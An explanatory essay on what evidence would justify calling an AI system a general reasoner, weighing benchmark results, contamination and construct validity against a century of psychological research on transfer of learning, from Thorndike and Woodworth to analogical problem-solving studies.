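# What Evidence Would Justify Claiming That an AI System Reasons in a General Way

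## The claim, its rival explanation and the kinds of evidence

General reasoning is the ability to use the same skill to work out answers in many different domains, including domains absent from training. AI laboratories, academics and commentators often credit AI systems with this ability, usually on the basis of scores on particular tests. Psychologists have argued over the same inference about people since 1901, when Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth studied whether practice at one task improves performance at another.

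The AI systems in dispute are mostly language models, which are programs that take in text and predict how it continues. Developers first pretrain a model by adjusting its internal numbers, often billions of them, until it predicts well across an enormous collection of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more deliberately chosen set of examples. Many developers also use reinforcement learning with checkable answers. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt (for example, whether the number matches or the code runs), and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write or compute intermediate steps before it answers. The name comes from the everyday sense of reasoning, which Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes as arriving at a sound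 conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from each other.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), if a model does well on a benchmark of mathematics problems, most researchers credit it with mathematical reasoning without investigating further.

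Some people go much further. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, argued that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent artificial systems already exist (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). The argument resumed in November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, mocked the view that language models only recombine text they have seen. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the proof amazing but still doubted that the method is very general. He compared it to Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 but could do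 little besides play chess.

Forecasts of AI progress depend on which explanation is right. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything with a definite test, which he thinks includes building better AI. *General Reasoning in LLMs*, a series of posts that began in June 2024, states that scenarios in which AI speeds up AI research need models that can reason in domains new to them. The series ultimately finds no fundamental obstacle. It gives an 85% probability that language models will contribute meaningfully to AI research if progress continues as expected, and an 80% probability that they will match most humans at most cognitive tasks.

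Claiming that a model reasons in a general way also affects how much people trust it. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, points out that people understand "reasoning" as they would if it described a person. They expect someone who reasons well to handle both a complicated legal case and a mathematics problem. A user who expects the same of a model will give it work that nobody has tested it on.

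### Three claims in one sentence

The claim that an AI system "reasons in a general way" may be about breadth, meaning that the system succeeds at many kinds of task. It may be about reach, meaning that the system succeeds at kinds of task outside its training. Or it may mean that one shared process inside the system produces the successes. People shift between these meanings without noticing, but evidence that settles the question of breadth can leave open whether a shared process produces the successes.

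Two hypothetical systems could each score 90% on the same hundred kinds of task but work differently. System A has a separate procedure for each kind and a switch that picks the right one, while System B uses a single procedure for all of them. They have the same breadth, and no average of the hundred scores would distinguish them. Testing them on a new kind of task might, because System A has no procedure made for it. But success on the new task wouldn't prove that a system uses one shared process, because it could also succeed by combining existing procedures or by having several fairly general methods.

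Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, put a version of this distinction into symbols. Let $f_M(t)$ be model $M$'s score on task $t$, between 0 and 1, and let $Q$ describe how often each task comes up. They define the model's generality as its average score,

$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}[f_M(t)].$$

What they call realism adds a hidden property of the model, $I(M)$, a list of $k$ numbers from which every score follows through some function $g_t$ specific to the task:

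$$E_R(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}[g_t(I(M))].$$

They argue that one can pursue the average without believing in the hidden property. This seems right, and the equations support the point more strongly than the paper does. With no limit on $g_t$, the realist equation can fit any table of scores. If $I(M)$ is just a serial number for each model, and $g_t$ looks up that model's score on task $t$, the equation holds even though nothing in it represents intelligence. The claim that there is a shared process has content only once somebody restricts what $I(M)$ and $g_t$ may be, or looks inside the model.

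Dhar and colleagues conclude that evaluators should measure generality and drop the hidden trait. That is sensible advice for someone choosing software for a known mix of jobs. It helps less with jobs that $Q$ leaves out, where the user needs some reason to expect the successes to continue. The psychologists Cronbach and Meehl (1955) had already made this point about counsellors in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. Counsellors must predict behaviour in situations for which nobody has checked the test, so they have to rely on a more general attribute behind the score.

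*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) warns against assuming that a reasoning model's written steps show the shared process. Models perform better in many domains when they write such text first, but why they do is less clear, and the paper finds little concrete evidence that the text is a record of thinking.

### Many narrow skills, and what would count against them

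The rival explanation is that the system has many narrow skills, each tied to a kind of task it met in training, rather than a general ability to reason. This explanation is worth taking seriously, partly because something similar is true of human experts. Perkins and Salomon (1992), in *Transfer of Learning*, review research on chess, physics problems and medical diagnosis in which expert performance depended on a large store of specialised knowledge. They add that general knowledge may still work alongside specialised knowledge, and a language model could likewise combine general reasoning with narrow skills. But pretraining covers so much text that a model with only narrow skills would still pass many tests.

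So both explanations may predict an impressive score. A result is evidence for one over the other only if it is more probable under that one, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures the strength of the evidence. The odds after the result should equal the odds before it multiplied by that ratio.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A system takes one familiar test, of a kind common in its training, and one unfamiliar test.

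| Result (invented numbers) | Probability under general reasoning | Probability under many narrow skills | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the familiar test | 0.9 | 0.8 | about 1.1 |
| Fails the familiar test | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Passes the unfamiliar test | 0.6 | 0.05 | 12 |
| Fails the unfamiliar test | 0.4 | 0.95 | about 0.4 |

Someone who starts at even odds should move to about 53% in favour of general reasoning if the system passes the familiar test, or to 92% if it passes the unfamiliar test instead. Passing the unfamiliar test is much stronger evidence because the narrow-skills system would so rarely manage it, even though the general reasoner is also less likely to pass it than the familiar test (0.6 against 0.9).

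Passing many familiar tests makes up less of the difference than multiplying their results suggests. Twenty-one passes at 1.125 each multiply to nearly 12, but that calculation assumes the tests are independent under each explanation, and they are not. A training collection that covers school algebra very likely covers school geometry too, so a narrow-skills system that passes one test will tend to pass the other, and the second pass adds almost no evidence. Cronbach and Meehl concluded about mental tests that many successful predictions about dissimilar behaviours carry more weight than predictions about very similar ones.

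The method's weak point is that researchers must use judgment to estimate the probability that a collection of narrow skills would pass a given test. They have to judge how much the test differs from the training data and what else could produce a pass, and most disagreements about particular experiments are over those judgments.

### Near and far transfer

Psychologists describe distance from training in terms of transfer, the effect of learning one task on performance in another. Transfer is near when the new task is much like the one learned, and far when it differs in content, context or form. Perkins and Salomon illustrate near transfer with a garage mechanic who repairs a new model of car whose engine has much the same design as earlier ones. Their example of far transfer is a chess player who applies the principle of controlling the centre to politics or investment.

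They also describe two routes to transfer. On what they call the low road, a familiar cue triggers a well-practised response, as when a car driver rents a truck, sees a steering wheel and a gear shift, and drives. The high road requires a deliberate search for an abstract pattern, such as the one shared by arteries and an electrical grid, which both deliver something to many points across a region. A stock of narrow skills would produce plenty of low-road transfer, since a slightly altered task still triggers the old procedure. Near transfer therefore provides little evidence for choosing between the two explanations, while far transfer provides more.

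Perkins and Salomon admit that "near" and "far" transfer are intuitive terms that imply no strict measure of closeness. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002) attributes a century of stalled argument about transfer to the lack of such a measure. It sets out nine dimensions along which a new task can differ from an old one, and rejects any single overall figure for far transfer because studies that differ on different dimensions do not measure the same thing.

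The difficulty is worse with language models. An experimenter who trains people on a task in a laboratory at least knows what the task was. Pretraining datasets are too large for anyone to read in full, and developers seldom publish them, so a claim that a task is unlike anything in the training data is usually an educated guess.

### What a score measures

Even when the distance is settled, we still have to establish what the test measures. A construct is an ability that a test is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a score as a measure of that ability.

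Cronbach and Meehl explained the idea with an imaginary test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The correlation needs no interpretation until someone offers it as evidence that X measures proneness to anxiety. A rival explanation is that X measures academic ambition, and ambitious students sweat when they fail. The investigator then finds that X also correlates with fraternity brothers' ratings of the students' tenseness, but has almost no correlation with social class or vocational aims. The ambition theory predicted otherwise, so these findings count against it. As with the probability ratio, the investigator is comparing how well each explanation predicts the evidence, but without assigning numbers.

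Forty years later, Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. The same benchmark may therefore be a fair measure of skill at school mathematics and a poor measure of general reasoning. He divided the ways an interpretation can fail into two kinds. The test can be too narrow and leave out parts of the construct, as a reasoning test made only of algebra would, or something irrelevant to the construct can raise or lower scores.

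AI research has been late to adopt these standards. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 expert reviewers examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that 18.5% of the benchmarks targeted reasoning. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and where the papers defined what they were measuring, the reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions contested.

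Researchers also disagree about what validity requires. The psychometrician Denny Borsboom argues that the construct must really exist and that differences in it must cause the differences in scores. This is very close to the claim of a shared process. Freiesleben thinks this standard is too demanding for language models at present, because researchers who look inside them have mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition. He prefers the looser standard of Cronbach and Meehl, under which a construct gets its meaning from a network of expected relations. For instance, reasoning scores should rise with working-memory scores and be unrelated to emotional-intelligence scores. Fitting this network shows only that a model behaves *as if* it had the ability, which may be enough to justify the word "reasoning" even if the process that produces the scores remains unknown.

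### Contamination

Messick called an irrelevant influence that raises test scores "construct-irrelevant easiness". One of his examples is a sight-reading exam in which the candidate happens to know the piece, so a fluent performance is no evidence of sight-reading.

For AI systems this is mostly a problem of contamination, where the training data includes the test items, close variants of them, or enough similar items to make the test familiar. Bean and colleagues expect contamination even when developers act in good faith. They also describe a slower form, in which a field works for years to raise its scores on one popular benchmark and ends up with methods fitted to that benchmark. The usual protection is a held-out test, whose items the testers keep from the developers and out of the training data.

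Even a small risk of contamination can greatly weaken the evidence from a pass. In the invented example of the unfamiliar test, a pass favored general reasoning by 12 to 1. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the test leaked into training, and that a leaked test behaves like the familiar one. The probability of a pass is then 0.63 under general reasoning ($0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.9$) and 0.125 under many narrow skills ($0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.8$), so the ratio drops from 12 to about 5. If the chance of a leak is one in two, the ratio drops below 2.

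### Lacking an ability and failing to show it

Failures need to be interpreted as carefully as passes. Cronbach and Meehl mention a mathematics test on which students often misread the questions, so a low score may have little to do with mathematical ability. Reading is an auxiliary demand here, something a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure.

People can also have the knowledge a task needs and fail to use it. Perkins and Salomon describe experiments by Simon and Hayes with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving rings of different sizes between three pegs. The experimenters disguised the puzzle as a story about three monsters passing crystal globes to one another. People who had worked out a strategy for one version usually failed to use it on the other, but could do so once somebody pointed out the connection.

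The AI literature has its own version of this dispute. In 2025 a team at Apple reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapses once problems pass a certain complexity, and interpreted this as a limit on their reasoning. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, accepted that the scores collapsed but blamed the experimental set-up. In a similar case, *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports that models with strong scores on established reasoning benchmarks struggled with tasks in invented languages, and suggests that at least some of the benchmarks may never have measured what their makers said. That may well be so, but the models may also have struggled because working in an invented language brings demands of its own.

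To find out, researchers can remove the suspected demand, or test it separately, and see whether the score recovers. Bean and colleagues recommend this for strict answer formats, which 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed impose. Until someone does this, a failure may carry almost no information. Suppose the invented unfamiliar test is presented as a grid that any system, whatever its reasoning, misreads nine times in ten, and that a misreading always causes failure. A pass then has probability 0.06 under general reasoning and 0.005 under many narrow skills, so it is still 12 times as likely under general reasoning. A failure has probability 0.94 under general reasoning and 0.995 under many narrow skills, a ratio of about 0.94, compared with about 0.4 on a grid that every system could read.

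## Thorndike and Woodworth in 1901: training one skill and testing another

At the end of the nineteenth century, many educators defended teaching Latin and mathematics on the grounds that hard subjects strengthen the mind as exercise strengthens a muscle. This doctrine, called formal discipline, goes back to Plato's *Republic*. Joseph Payne, who lectured on education, credited arithmetic, for example, with forming habits of attention, orderly argument and accuracy. Formal discipline amounts to a claim that reasoning is one shared ability, and that training it on any subject improves it for all subjects.

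Thorndike and Woodworth reported experiments on this claim in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901), the first of three papers. They tested people on one task, trained them on another until they had clearly improved, and repeated the first test. If nothing else changed in the meantime, the difference between the two test scores measures transfer.

Thorndike and Woodworth studied tasks that were very similar to each other, because everyday observation and some preliminary experiments had already persuaded them that practice at noticing words does nothing for mental arithmetic. They wanted to know how quickly the benefit of training fades as the task changes. They did not test Latin or reasoning, but they argued that if the benefit faded quickly even between similar tasks, it was unlikely to extend from Latin to everything else.

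### Areas of paper and letters on a page

In one experiment, six people estimated the areas of about 125 pieces of paper, with three squares of known size in front of them for comparison. They then practised on paper rectangles of 10 to 100 square centimetres, looking up the true area after each guess. After one to two thousand guesses, they took the original test again without being able to check their answers. Some of the test pieces were rectangles of the same shape as those in training, and others were triangles, circles and irregular figures of similar size.

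The table gives each person's average error after training as a percentage of the error before, so lower figures mean more improvement.

| Person | Training rectangles, answers checked | Same shape, unchecked | Other shapes, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| T. | 31% | 67% | 70% |
| Be. | 45% | 29% | 19% |
| Br. | 37% | 61% | 83% |
| J. W. | 77% | 111% | 175% |
| W. | 83% | 26% | 118% |
| E. B. | 8% | 42% | 75% |

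The first column of percentages is a poor measure because errors fell so fast in the first few guesses that the figure depends on where you start counting. Thorndike and Woodworth acknowledged this and relied more on comparing the two unchecked columns. Five of the six people did better on the familiar shape than on the others, although the difference for T. was tiny. J. W. and W. got worse at the other shapes.

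Thorndike and Woodworth then asked whether even "estimating rectangles" was a single skill. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for rectangles of 41 square centimetres, but only 3.1 for rectangles of 42. If one skill covered both sizes, the errors should have been nearly equal, apart from chance. In that person's results, 7 of the 90 differences between neighbouring sizes were more than twice their probable value, when chance alone would produce about 4. The probability of getting at least 7 by chance was about 0.12, which they mistakenly reported as odds of 7 to 1 in favour of a real difference in skill. The 0.12 is the probability of the result if chance alone was responsible, not the probability that chance alone was responsible. Their calculation also assumed that the differences were independent, but an unusual error at 66 square centimetres affects the comparisons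 with both 65 and 67. In four of the six sets of results the calculated probability was below 0.003, so some of the unevenness was probably real, though the evidence is weaker than those figures suggest.

Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that the mind is "a machine for making particular reactions to particular situations". This is very close to the explanation that a language model has many narrow skills.

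In the third paper, Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) turned to tasks more like schoolwork. Five people practised marking every word that contained both *e* and *s*. Before and after this training, they marked words with other pairs of letters, misspelled words, and the letter A on a sheet of random capitals. On these other tasks, training improved speed more than accuracy, and neither gain carried over in full. In other tests, individuals trained for longer. One, W., spent about 250 minutes marking English verbs, which cut the time for a set of pages from 617 to 431 seconds and the errors from 22 to 11. On other parts of speech, W.'s time fell by only about 4%, while errors rose from 15 to 50.

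### How much the experiments could show

Each main experiment had only five or six people, so a modest amount of transfer could easily have gone unnoticed. Speed and accuracy often moved in opposite directions, and Thorndike and Woodworth had no way to decide how many seconds saved made up for one missed word. They called their experiments "rough" and warned against taking individual records too seriously.

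The area experiment had no untrained group for comparison, so some of the improvement may have come from taking the test twice. For the word-marking experiment, eight other people took three of the tests twice with no training in between. Their times fell to 95%, 91% and 86% of what they had been, while their total omissions rose from 58 to 78. Many of the apparent gains from training were no larger than these. For example, after about 90 minutes of marking French verbs, one person took 90% as long as before to mark words with certain letters and 94% as long to mark English parts of speech. But a missing control group mostly makes transfer look larger than it is, so this weakness does little to support formal discipline.

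A more serious problem is that the experiments were very different from the schooling the doctrine was about. People trained for a few hours on tasks such as marking verbs or searching for letters, which required little understanding. A defender of Latin could accept every result and still maintain that years of studying grammar teach something these tasks cannot. Thorndike and Woodworth also measured only how well people performed on a single retest. They acknowledged that training might not improve performance on a new task but still help people learn it faster.

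Thorndike and Woodworth thought correlations between abilities would be a "neater" test than training. If improving one ability improves another, people who are good at the first should tend to be good at the second. But inborn talent for both could produce the same pattern, so they treated only a missing correlation as informative.

### Identical elements

Thorndike and Woodworth explained the transfer that did occur by proposing that practice on one task improves performance on another only where the two contain identical elements. Thorndike later gave the example of addition, which helps with multiplication because multiplying involves a lot of adding. On this theory, learning Latin helps with French to the extent that the two languages share words and forms, but it does not improve reasoning in general.

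Thorndike and Woodworth never define "element" in the papers, and they usually identify the shared elements after seeing the results. The subject Be. improved more on the unfamiliar shapes than on the familiar one, which seems to count against the theory. They explained that Be. had noticed a constant tendency to misjudge in one direction and learned to correct for it, and that this habit was an element common to all shapes. When speed improved more than accuracy in the word-marking tests, they suggested that the shared element might be habits of eye movement. Both explanations are plausible, but the National Academies' *Transfer* (1994) points out that it is circular to observe transfer first and then infer which elements must have produced it. If the theory can explain any result this way, none of the results support it.

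Even someone who tried to name the elements in advance could easily choose the wrong ones. The National Academies describe an experiment in which English–German bilinguals said the same sentence 12 times, speeding up until it took them about two seconds. They then said it in the other language just as quickly, even though the words and mouth movements were different. In another experiment, people solved problems such as "is B + 2 = D?" by counting along the alphabet. At first each extra step added 486 milliseconds to the response time, but after 12 sessions of nearly 500 problems it added only 45. When the experimenters changed the letters but kept the procedure the same, the time per step returned almost to its original level.

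The bilinguals should have had to start again if the elements are movements, and the people doing alphabet arithmetic should have kept most of their speed if the elements are procedures. The usual explanations are that the bilinguals had practised a meaning shared by both languages, while the people doing alphabet arithmetic had memorised answers to particular problems. To test the theory, a researcher has to decide which kind of element a task depends on before seeing whether the skill transfers.

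### A principle, and the school curriculum

Charles Judd, an educational psychologist, published the best-known reply in 1908. He had two groups of boys throw darts at a target under water. Light bends as it leaves the water, so the target appears out of place. One group had learned about this effect, called refraction, and the other had not. With the target 12 inches down, the groups did about equally well. But when Judd raised it to 4 inches, the boys who understood refraction soon did better. The aim both groups had learned at 12 inches was now wrong, and understanding refraction helped the boys correct it.

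In 1941 Gordon Hendrickson and William Schroeder repeated the experiment with boys firing air guns. The boys who had learned about refraction did modestly better at both depths. This gives some support to Judd's conclusion that people can carry a general principle from one situation to another, at least when both tasks involve hitting a target under water.

Thorndike could reconcile this result with identical elements by saying that the principle of refraction was itself the shared element. In 1903 he had already included general principles and ideas of method in his list. Counting principles as elements makes the theory more believable but also less opposed to general reasoning, since a principle can apply to many tasks. Judd's experiment avoids the circularity because he chose the principle and taught it to one group before changing the depth.

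Thorndike tested formal discipline more directly in the 1920s. He and his colleagues gave high-school pupils tests of thinking a year apart and compared the gains of pupils who had taken different subjects. The first study covered more than 8,000 pupils in 1922–23, and a second added about 5,000 in 1925–26. Averaged over both studies, the gain associated with algebra, geometry and trigonometry was +3.0 points, compared with +0.8 for both Latin and French and physical training, and −0.5 for dramatic art. Pupils who began with high scores tended to gain more whatever they studied. Thorndike concluded that Latin and Greek had seemed to produce good thinkers because good thinkers had chosen to study them.

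These results count against the view that Latin has special powers, but the differences between subjects were not very stable. The figure for civics, economics and related subjects was +0.3 in the first study and +5.5 in the second, a larger change than the gap between mathematics and drama. Pupils also chose their own courses. Since all the pupils were at school, the comparison could show whether one subject trained thinking better than another, but not whether schooling as a whole improved it.

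### Counting the elements

In work published between 1985 and 1989, Singley and John Anderson found a way to list the elements before measuring transfer. They described a skill as a set of production rules of the form "if this is the situation, then do that". An example for the text editor Emacs is "if the goal is to delete the current line, then press control-K". Two tasks share an element when they use the same rule. According to the National Academies, Singley and Anderson wrote 107 such rules, which together could carry out edits in three text editors.

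Taatgen, in *The Nature and Transfer of Cognitive Skills* (2013), gives a detailed account of the experiment. Secretarial students with no experience of text editing worked for three hours a day over six days. Some used one editor throughout, while others switched. Two of the editors, ED and EDT, showed a single line of text at a time, and Emacs showed a whole page. Students new to ED took 115 seconds per edit on their first day. Those who had used it for two days took 44 seconds on the third. Students who switched to ED on the third day, after two days of EDT, took 46 seconds. Transfer is the improvement from practising the other editor divided by the improvement from practising the same one:

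$$\frac{115-46}{115-44} = \frac{69}{71} \approx 97\%.$$

Predicted transfer is calculated from the rules alone. Suppose that planning how to reach the right line in ED takes 20 rule steps, counting a rule each time it is used, and that 15 of those steps use rules already learned with EDT. The predicted transfer is then 15/20, or 75%. These counts are invented, but 75% is what Singley and Anderson predicted from their rules for this part of the task. The students' actual transfer was 91%.

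They made six such comparisons, covering two stages of an edit and different pairs of editors. The predictions put the six in almost the right order, with the most transfer between the two line editors, but each was too low by 14 to 35 percentage points. The largest gap was for planning an edit within a line after moving to Emacs, where predicted transfer was 27% and measured transfer was 62%. The National Academies describe the data as strongly supporting the theory. The order of the results does support it, but the students also carried over something that the rules left out.

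Taatgen's solution is to divide the rules into smaller pieces, each of which moves or compares one item of information, whatever the item is. His model gives 57% for the same comparison, which is closer to the students' results. But he built it long after those results were known, so the fit is less impressive than a successful prediction made beforehand would have been. The smaller pieces also allow transfer between tasks that look nothing alike. In his model, learning to count from 2 to 4 helps with answering whether a canary is an animal, because both tasks involve following a chain of remembered facts (2, 3, 4, or canary, bird, animal) to a target.

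A routine that works equally well on numbers and animals is a small piece of general reasoning, so Thorndike's theory does not have to mean that all skills are narrow. How narrow a skill is depends on how large the shared elements are and how many tasks use them, which people have to find out by experiment.

*Transfer of Skills Among Programming Languages* (Anderson, 1995) reports that people who had learned to code in LISP, Prolog or Pascal gained little or nothing in speed or accuracy when they started coding in another of the three. The production-rule theory predicts this, because the tutoring software for each language used completely different rules. Anderson had written these rules to teach programming, not to explain the absence of transfer, so this is a better test of the theory than one in which the elements were chosen after the results were known.

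Other parts of the skill did carry over. Students who moved from Prolog to LISP read the instructions faster, but only in passages about concepts the two languages share. Among people who already knew both languages, solving a problem in one reduced the time they spent planning a solution in the other, but not writing it. They tended to reuse their first method even when a different one suited the second language better. Anderson concluded that programming skill was more closely tied to the notation than he had thought in 1989, and that his view had moved partway back towards Thorndike's.

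## The radiation problem: whether people use what they know without a hint

The students who switched text editors could easily see that their earlier practice was relevant, because they were still editing text. In everyday life, people often have to notice for themselves that something they know applies to a new problem. *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) distinguished noticing a connection from being able to use it once someone points it out.

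The psychologist Karl Duncker devised the radiation problem. A patient will die of a stomach tumour that surgeons cannot remove. A strong enough ray would destroy the tumour, but it would also destroy the healthy tissue it passes through, while a weaker ray would harm neither. How can the doctor destroy the tumour and spare the tissue? One answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions at once, so that they combine only at the tumour. About 10% of students think of this unaided.

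Before trying the problem, some students read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but they all contain mines that only a large force would set off. The general divides his army into small groups and sends them down different roads to arrive at the same time. The story has no doctors or rays, but its solution has the same structure as the solution to the radiation problem.

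In the first experiment, the experimenters told students to use the story as a hint. All ten students who read it found the solution with several rays, though three needed a further reminder. None of the ten students without a story found it. Students who read versions in which the general used a single open road or dug a tunnel tended to suggest sending rays down the oesophagus or operating on the patient. The stories steered people towards particular solutions, which a general warming-up effect would not explain.

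In a later experiment, 27 students memorised three stories, including the one about the general, for what they thought was a memory test. They then tried the tumour problem. The experimenters told 12 of them that one of the stories might give them a hint, and 11 of the 12 (92%) found the solution. Only 3 of the 15 students who were not told this (20%) found it. Two of those three gave incomplete solutions and said they had not thought of using the stories, so perhaps only one of the 15 noticed that the general's story was relevant. Forgetting cannot explain the difference, since both groups had recalled about three-quarters of that story. Pedone et al. (2001) say that remembering the story and noticing its relevance are major obstacles in these experiments.

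Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, put the typical rates at about 10% with no story, 30% with the story and 75% with the story and a hint. Some of the people who read the story would have solved the problem anyway. If that share is 10%, and a fraction $x$ of the others use the story unprompted, then

$$0.10 + 0.90x = 0.30, \quad \text{so } x \approx 0.22.$$

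The same calculation for people who got the hint gives about 0.72. So of the people who could use the story when told to, only about three in ten used it unprompted.

### Comparing two stories

Gick and Holyoak's *Schema induction and analogical transfer* (1983) looked for ways to help people extract the general principle. In some experiments, people read a second story, about a fire chief who puts out a blaze by having a circle of people throw buckets of water at it all at once. They then described how the two stories were alike. People who read two such stories solved the tumour problem more often than people who read one, both before and after a hint. Those whose descriptions captured more of the shared idea also did better.

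This left open whether the second story itself helped or comparing the two stories did. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, gave everyone in the groups below two stories but asked only some people to compare them. The right-hand column includes the people who had already found the solution without a hint.

| Two stories, then the tumour problem | Solved before a hint | Solved in total |
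|---|---|---|
| Compared, tested at once | 47% | 68% |
| Not compared, tested at once | 16% | 74% |
| Compared, tested after 30 minutes | 11% | 71% |
| Not compared, tested after 30 minutes | 10% | 58% |
| Compared, tested after a week | 7% | 47% |
| Not compared, tested after a week | 6% | 38% |

When the test followed immediately, comparing the stories roughly tripled the unprompted rate but made no clear difference to the total. Comparison seems to have helped people notice the connection, which most could already use once they were told to look. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) call comparison the best-established way to promote this kind of transfer.

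However, the benefit disappeared in the people tested after 30 minutes. They had spent the time filling in a questionnaire for a different study, and that was enough to lower the unprompted rate to what it would be with no story. In later experiments Catrambone and Holyoak obtained some unprompted transfer even after a week. But they used three stories, asked detailed questions about them, and reworded the tumour problem to emphasise a feature it shared with the stories, which comes close to giving a hint.

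Holyoak and Koh suspected that even the 30% rate might be too high, because people who read a story in an experiment and immediately get a problem may guess that the two are related. They therefore tested students whose psychology textbook had explained the tumour problem and its solution, and whose class had discussed it three to seven days earlier. In what seemed to be an unrelated experiment, the students had to repair the filament of a sealed light bulb with a laser that would break the glass at full strength. Of these students, 81% suggested using several weak lasers, compared with 10% of students who had used other textbooks.

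A laser is much more like a ray than an army is, so this is transfer between more similar problems. It still shows that people can make a connection days later with no hint. Seventeen of the 18 students who had learned the solution to the tumour problem used it on the light bulb. Holyoak and Koh attribute this to people searching their memories partly by surface features, such as lasers and rays, even when those features have nothing to do with why a solution works.

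### What a prompt gives away

Having a piece of knowledge, using it when told to, and using it unprompted are different abilities, and many tests of AI systems measure only the second. Gick and Holyoak's hint did not identify the right story or explain how an army resembles a ray, yet it raised the share of people who solved the problem from 20% to 92%. A prompt to a language model often gives more help than that. It may state the rules just before the question, include worked examples of the same kind, or name the method to use. If the model succeeds, we know it can apply what the prompt pointed to, but not whether it would have thought to do so without that help.

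To test whether a model uses what it knows without a hint, a tester could ask it to state the relevant principle, solve a problem with a hint, and solve the same problem without one. Each request needs a separate conversation, because otherwise the model could read the principle it had just stated. The tumour problem would be a poor choice, because textbooks have printed its solution for decades. Even without a hint, a problem that looks like an exam question suggests that it has an answer, since exam questions usually do, so a stricter test would hide the problem in ordinary work.

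How much this matters depends on the claim. The prompted result is enough to show that a system can follow a method someone has chosen for it. If the claim is that the system can do research on its own, the unprompted result is more relevant, because nobody will tell it which knowledge to use.

### Whether transfer is rare

In 1993 the psychologist Douglas Detterman argued that transfer hardly ever happens. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* (Schwartz, Bransford and Sears, 2005) quotes him as saying that "most studies fail to find transfer" and that the others succeed only by generous criteria. He therefore advised teachers, "if you want people to learn something, teach it to them" (quoted in Econlib, 2011). He also complained that in many experiments credited with finding transfer, researchers tell people to use what they have just learned. By his standard, the 92% in the experiment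 with three stories shows mainly that students can follow an instruction.

Detterman was right that a hint removes the hardest part of the task. But students who got the hint still had to work out that small groups of soldiers correspond to weak rays, which nobody had taught them. Their success is evidence that they have some ability to reason by analogy, but not that they habitually look for analogies.

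Schwartz and colleagues think transfer seems rare because of how researchers test for it. Detterman defined transfer as the degree to which people repeat a behaviour in a new situation. The usual test gives people one attempt, with no feedback and nothing to consult. Schwartz and colleagues would also count it as transfer when earlier learning helps people learn the new task, which they call preparation for future learning.

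Their main example is an experiment in which Kay Burgess asked ten- and eleven-year-olds and college students to plan how to increase the number of bald eagles in their state. Both groups produced unworkable plans, so by the usual test the college students' extra years of education had not helped them. Burgess then asked what they would like to know. The children asked what eagles eat and how big they are, while the college students asked what kinds of ecosystem support eagles and what had caused their decline.

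The college students' questions seem more useful, but the experiment is weak evidence that schooling transferred. College students are older, and colleges select them partly for ability. Burgess also didn't measure whether the better questions led to faster learning. Widening the definition is risky too, because researchers who can look for transfer in speed, accuracy, questions or later learning will probably find it somewhere, so they need to choose the measure in advance. Still, the wider definition covers a possibility that Thorndike and Woodworth had left open.

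### Nine ways for two tasks to differ

Part of the disagreement is about which differences between tasks make transfer "far". Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci's taxonomy in *When and where do we apply what we learn?* has three dimensions for what people transfer and six for the context. The first three are the kind of skill (such as a fixed procedure or a general principle), the change in performance that researchers measure, and the demands on memory. The context can differ in field of knowledge, physical setting, time elapsed, purpose of the task, social setting and modality, such as speech or writing.

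*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) presents ProofGrid, 15 tasks in which language models write, check and repair proofs in abstract logic. Many of the tasks use a simple proof language that fits in a short prompt, and a program checks the proofs. To show how far the taxonomy applies to AI, the table codes the proof-writing tasks alongside Gick and Holyoak's experiment with three stories and no hint. The coding involves some judgment.

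| Dimension | General's story, then tumour problem | Model's training, then ProofGrid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of skill | General principle | Rules of logic and ways to combine them |
| Change in performance | Whether people find the new approach | Whether the proof is correct |
| Memory demands | Recall the story, see its relevance, apply it | Choose and apply rules stated in the prompt |
| Field of knowledge | Warfare to medicine | Mathematics, logic and much else to abstract symbols |
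| Physical setting | Same session | No clear equivalent |
| Time | Minutes | No clear equivalent |
| Purpose | Memory test to problem solving | Predicting text and earning rewards to taking a test |
| Social setting | Alone both times | Alone both times |
| Modality | Written both times | Written both times, in unusual notation |

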